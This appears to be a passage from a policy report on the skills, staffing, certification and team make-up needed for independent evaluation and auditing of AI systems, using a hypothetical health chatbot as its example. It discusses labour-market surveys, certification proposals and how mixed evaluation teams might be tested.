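| Skill | What it contributes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning testing | Fixes the model version and repeats each case in several wordings | One lucky answer passes for reliable advice |
| Experimental design and statistics | Chooses the comparison group and the number of patients | The chatbot gets credit for the results of keener patients |
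| Psychological measurement | Checks that a score captures what it is supposed to | Patients' satisfaction passes for safety |
| Interface research | Watches patients describe symptoms and read the replies | Tests with complete case descriptions hide what patients leave out |
| Ethics and law | Settles consent, which groups to compare and which errors matter most | The team collects health data it isn't allowed to use |
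| Knowledge of the field of use | Writes realistic cases and judges the answers | The answer key recommends the wrong level of care |

Some faults take two of these skills to fix. On the urgency scale mentioned earlier, for example, advice to see a doctor the same day counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor knows how much that difference matters to a patient, and a measurement specialist knows how to change the scale.

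*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives a similar list, which includes adversarial testing, data analysis, experiments, interviewing and knowledge of the setting. It adds that a team may need people who know the affected community. As an example, it cites Waters's 2025 accessibility framework, which calls for red teams that include people with disabilities and for field tests in homes, workplaces and public spaces. A blind patient who uses a screen reader could find a fault in the chatbot that doctors and engineers might not think to look for.

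Professionals who already do this work emphasise other skills. They often call the work AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and includes audits. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in assurance, model evaluation, standards and certification for two non-profits, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The interviewees named three core areas: technical knowledge, law and policy, and corporate risk management. Some also valued social science methods, but neither psychological measurement nor interface research was a core area. A firm that hired only for the core areas could check the chatbot's accuracy and paperwork and still not notice that patients misunderstand its advice.

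### Too few people

A "skills gap" can mean that there are too few evaluators, that people with the necessary skills work in separate departments, or that people disagree on what a competent evaluator must know. These problems need different solutions. More training places, for example, would do little for a hospital whose statistician never meets the team testing its chatbot.

The consultancy Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 97% of respondents identified at least one skills gap in the AI labour market. It also found that 57% of businesses had a technical skills gap and 30% had a non-technical one. Even if no business had both, these would add up to only 87%, so the 97% must come from a different question or a different set of respondents. The 97% figure is better evidence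 that nearly every respondent could name a missing skill than that nearly every business is short of staff.

Gardiner & Theobald found that 35% of organisations struggled to fill AI roles, most often because candidates lacked work experience (31%) or technical skills (30%). But they asked about AI jobs in general, so a firm that can't find a programmer counts as much as one that can't find an evaluator. Employers may also under-report shortages of non-technical skills, since a company that has never employed an interface researcher may not realise it needs one.

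The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 12,500 people work in the UK's AI assurance sector, and reports that assurance firms, particularly small ones, struggle to attract and retain people with the right skills. It doesn't give the number of firms that reported this or the number of vacant posts. The 12,500 includes everyone the sector employs, not only evaluators. The government also has an interest in the sector's growth, and forecasts that the industry's value could rise from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035.

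Firms told the UK government that they had difficulty finding employees with "the full range of skills", which isn't the same as a shortage of people with each skill. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job that requires three unrelated skills, and one in ten applicants has each skill. About 100 applicants have any given skill, but only about one has all three. A firm that wants all three skills in one person will report a severe shortage, even though it would have plenty of choice if it hired three people. Small firms complain most about the shortage, and they are the least able to hire three people.

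Evidence from AI safety, a neighbouring field that employs many evaluators of the most capable models, is no stronger. The AI Evaluation Programme, a training course, says that safety institutes and leading laboratories worldwide are short of evaluation experts, a claim that could help it attract students. MATS Research, which prepares people for jobs in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of the available material, concludes that senior people are scarce but warns that many of the only sources available are outdated or unreliable.

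Regulators' more specific problem is pay. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has advertised posts at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, but technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. This gap explains why the office would find it hard to hire experts in machine-learning testing. It is a much weaker explanation for any difficulty in hiring lawyers, psychologists or nurses, because AI companies rarely offer them such sums.

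National authorities are at an earlier stage. EU law requires them to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, as the explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu notes. But Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (April 2026) reported that only a few EU countries had designated their authorities. Nine, including Germany and the Netherlands, had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. Such a regulator probably has engineers and lawyers, but it would have to look elsewhere for someone who understands triage. These facts show that many countries were not ready, but not how many evaluators any authority employs or lacks.

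A shortage of people is therefore plausible for technical posts at regulators and for small assurance firms. Nobody has published a comparison of the number of vacant evaluation posts with the number of qualified people looking for one, which would show whether there is a shortage of evaluators in general.

### The right people in separate departments

*Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analysed US job postings for privacy staff on LinkedIn and found that more than half mentioned AI. Employers often added responsibility for AI governance to existing privacy roles, although dedicated governance posts also exist. For a hospital, this could mean that the person answerable for the chatbot's fairness works in the data protection office and sees the test results only after the engineers have finished. The postings can't confirm this, since they describe the work employers want done and not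 which staff talk to each other.

Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, says more directly that specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, in many cases failed to intervene early in the development of AI systems, though Xu gives no count. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people about evaluating products built on language models: six researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketing specialists. The interviews show that people with very different training do this work, but not how common each profession is, because the interviewers deliberately chose a varied sample.

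The best count of team membership comes from the interviews about uplift studies described earlier. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, 12 had domain experts on the team and 8 had social scientists. Between four and eight teams must therefore have had both, so at least half lacked one or both. These teams ran experiments on people, where one might expect social scientists to be most useful.

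Mixed teams were common but far from universal, and the figures don't establish that the missing experts worked in another department. A team without a social scientist may have had none available, seen no need for one, or had a biologist who was good at designing experiments. The sample is also small, and 14 of the 16 interviewees worked at US institutions.

Part of the separation may begin at university. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on an international workshop and a review of research programmes, reports that computing courses largely leave out ethics and train students to optimise systems without considering it. It also reports that many AI professionals see governance as an unwelcome burden. These are the views of people who work on responsible AI, and a survey of what computing degrees teach would be stronger evidence. The claim that expertise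 exists but is badly connected is therefore believable, but it has largely not been measured.

### No agreed standard of competence

The data on the absence of a standard are much better, because anyone can check whether one exists. The UK government found several certificates in AI assurance, none issued by an organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation service. It also had the Alan Turing Institute study the skills of AI auditors. The study concluded that auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. It also found that audit firms mostly train staff themselves because suitable courses are expensive or impractical, and that newcomers have no clear route into the work.

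*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that more than half of the documents specified no auditor role and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. In aviation, by comparison, third-party auditors must complete training in a particular quality management standard. Over 66% of the audits reviewed were concepts or proposals, so the findings reflect the research literature more than auditing practice.

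Practitioners report similar confusion. Participants in a September 2025 workshop discussed the lack of defined roles, reporting lines, career paths and standard skills for people who work on responsible AI, according to techUK (2025), the trade association for UK technology companies. Groves and colleagues found that their interviewees disagreed about how to use the word "audit". Those from financial services wanted to reserve it for a formal process with set consequences, while others used it as a convenient label for their services.

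This claim has the best support of the three. Today's evaluators may still be good at their jobs, since a field can have skilled people before it has an exam for them. But without one, a ministry choosing between two firms has little besides their reputations to judge them by.

### Mixed teams and people trained in several fields

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed generally preferred a team of specialists over generalists who know a little about everything. One reason is that a team often doesn't know at the start which expertise it will need. An evaluation of the chatbot might begin as a test of accuracy and turn into a dispute about consent.

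A firm may have to hire more people than it can afford, and the specialists have to understand one another. A lawyer has to explain a rule on discrimination well enough for an engineer to turn it into a test, and the engineer has to explain the result well enough for the lawyer to judge whether it matters. RAi UK says such collaboration needs deliberate organisation, a shared vocabulary and people willing to work outside their comfort zone.

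An alternative is to train people to connect the fields, even if they aren't experts in all of them. The clearest example is the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which ran for five months in 2026. In *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, Mason-Williams (2026), a participant, reports that the programme took 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants. The funder Coefficient Giving covered the cost, so fellows attended for free. Teaching drew on psychometrics, statistics, AI and human-computer interaction, and covered performance, reliability, safety and effects on society. Speakers came from government institutes, research organisations and AI companies. The programme ended with a week in Valencia, where fellows presented research and joined workshops on governance and red teaming.

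This curriculum includes the two topics that the assurance professionals left out of their core areas. At least 560 people applied to learn the subject and couldn't get a place, so any talent shortage may reflect a lack of places, or of money to pay for them, more than a lack of interest. However, the number of applicants doesn't show how many were suitable.

There is little evidence of the course's results. Mason-Williams, a doctoral student, reports learning to question whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure, which is what the course should teach. But this is one satisfied participant, and the course has published no test of fellows' skills and no record of the jobs they went on to. The rejected applicants would make a useful comparison group. If the organisers drew lots among equally good candidates next time, they could give those accepted and those rejected the same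 flawed evaluation a year later and see which group found more of the flaws.

The academic directors of the International Programme on AI Evaluation present the subject as unsettled. The programme's *Open Problems in AI Evaluation* lists 39 problems, including the poor evaluation of humans working with AI and the uneven independence and diversity of evaluators. The AI Evaluation Programme describes the course as a step towards a master's degree, so its teachers would be training specialists in methods they consider inadequate. That is normal in a young science, but it makes it harder to say what a graduate should be certified to do.

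### Certification and its critics

Certification would address the missing standard most directly. Nearly all of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought some form of it would help clients recognise qualified evaluators and make it harder for weak providers to sell their services. They disagreed about who should issue the certificates, and many suggested their own organisation.

How well a certificate indicates competence depends on the exam. Suppose half of all candidates are competent, and an exam passes 90% of them and 40% of the others. A certificate holder has a 69% chance of being competent, compared with 50% for candidates overall. If the exam passes everyone who pays, the figure stays at 50%, and clients may feel more confident for no reason. One interviewee said that some certifications "just look nice" and others show real ability, but that it is hard to tell them apart.

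Groves and colleagues describe two further problems with certification. Experienced evaluators already get work and may not bother with an exam, so a certificate could come to mark its holder as a beginner. Certificates may also go out of date. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating systems that act autonomously were 80% different from those for earlier generative models. Skills in experimental design or interviewing should stay useful for longer, so an exam focused on the latest testing software would lose its value fastest.

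They propose separate tracks, so that an evaluator could qualify in general methods and then in a field such as healthcare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar proposal for auditors of the most capable models, with a basic level in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by specialist endorsements. It recommends that the supervisory body's board include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, so that neither industry controls it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* favours approaches based on how evaluators perform. An examiner could, for example, plant faults in a test version of the chatbot and see which ones a candidate finds.

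The UK government decided in 2025 that a regulated profession would be premature, and planned a consortium to prepare for one. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium began work in June 2026, and its first-year mandate includes a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs the consortium and had previously called for assurance professionals to be registered. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes the framework as a building block for a future profession. BCS knows how to run professional qualifications, but it has an interest in the outcome because it already offers a certificate in the ethical development of AI.

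The European Commission is working on a different instrument, a system for scoring outside organisations that evaluate general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models and could cause harm on a large scale. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, and experts from 19 organisations took part. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications, such as knowledge of the field and skill in assessing risks, and on their managerial, financial and operational independence from the developer. Participants were broadly positive but raised concerns and asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence.

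The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for people with experience of high-quality evaluations, a record of influential work on governance, or both. Such people know what good work involves, but some could later be scored under the rules they helped to shape, and they may undervalue skills they lack. The scheme wouldn't apply directly to the health chatbot, because it covers tests of the underlying model for large-scale risks. An organisation could score highly on those tests without ever having watched a patient use a chatbot.

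Scoring independence separately from skill is sensible, because skilled auditors aren't necessarily honest. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns of conflicts of interest when auditors also work as consultants. A firm that helped a provider prepare its fairness tests has a reason not to find fault with them later.

An easier step would be to tell readers who did the evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that every evaluation report state the evaluators' expertise, experience, formal credentials and perspectives. If a report on the chatbot listed only four engineers, the ministry would know to ask who had checked the medical answers. Evaluators would be reporting their own qualifications, but such claims are fairly easy to check when the person is named.

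### Shared tools and help from AI

If experts are scarce, they could put some of their knowledge into tools that others use. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees suggested standard templates for common uses of AI, such as hiring, where people's concerns are already well understood. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes shared guidance for outside evaluators on defining objectives, choosing benchmarks and keeping results comparable. A small firm that followed such guidance would avoid some basic mistakes without hiring a specialist.

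A tool also spreads its designers' mistakes. According to a World Privacy Forum report cited by the UK government, as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. In the earlier example, a program that applied the four-fifths rule would pass the chatbot despite the gap between native and non-native speakers, and a user with no training in fairness would have no reason to look further. It is therefore safer to use tools to save time for people who understand them than to replace those people.

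AI systems can take over more of the work than a template can. RAi UK reports that evaluations still require so much manual effort that they can't keep up with the number of systems, and AI could write reworded cases, run them and sort the answers. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), one of the few studies to test such help on people doing audits, had 71 students from a single university course try to make a generative AI system fail, with and without three assisting AI agents. The share of attacks that succeeded varied widely between students, so, as with patients and chatbots, an average benefit would not show whether the assistance helps a particular auditor. The results also don't show how professionals would do, or whether AI helps with other parts of an evaluation.

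The International Programme on AI Evaluation makes the deeper objection that using AI to evaluate AI is circular. Evaluators may neglect problems that AI misses and spend too much time on those it detects easily. For the chatbot, an AI assistant might suggest hundreds of rewordings and never mention that patients without a smartphone can't use it. The risk is smaller if people from the affected groups list their concerns first and AI then helps to test them. AI may also change which skills are scarce. If it does most of the programming and data analysis, a team could need fewer engineers but just as many people who can recruit patients, obtain their consent and decide which errors matter most.

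### Whether mixed teams evaluate better

None of these sources compares evaluations by mixed teams with those by single-field teams. Groves and colleagues report what practitioners believe, and Paskov and colleagues count who was on each team but do not relate this to the quality of the study.

The nearest thing to evidence is a case from software development, which concerns building a system more than evaluating one. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) analysed diaries kept by two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot. The first prototype answered from the company's manuals, and its answers often differed from how support staff solved problems. The engineers then redesigned it around procedures written by people and let support staff update the chatbot's knowledge and record unanswered questions. The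 case shows that frontline staff knew things the manuals didn't contain. It can't show how much their involvement improved the chatbot, because the engineers changed the software at the same time.

A mixed team could find more faults than specialists from a single field, but it could also lose that advantage, as an invented example shows. Suppose the health chatbot's faults are equally divided between software, interface and medicine, and a specialist finds 70% of the faults in their own field and 20% in each of the others. Three software specialists working independently would together find 97% of the software faults but only 49% of the rest, or 65% overall. One specialist from each field would find 81% of all the faults. But if the mixed team lost a fifth of its findings because members misunderstood or dismissed one another's concerns, it would also end up with 65%.

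The advantage of a mixed team therefore depends on how well its members communicate, which practitioners worry about but nobody has measured. To measure it, researchers could plant 30 faults in a copy of the chatbot, randomly assign teams of three to be mixed or from one field, and count the faults in each team's final report. If the share found typically varied by 15 percentage points between teams of the same kind, about 14 teams of each kind would be enough to detect a 16-point difference between mixed and single-field teams. That would take 84 people, only 13 more than the student auditing study.
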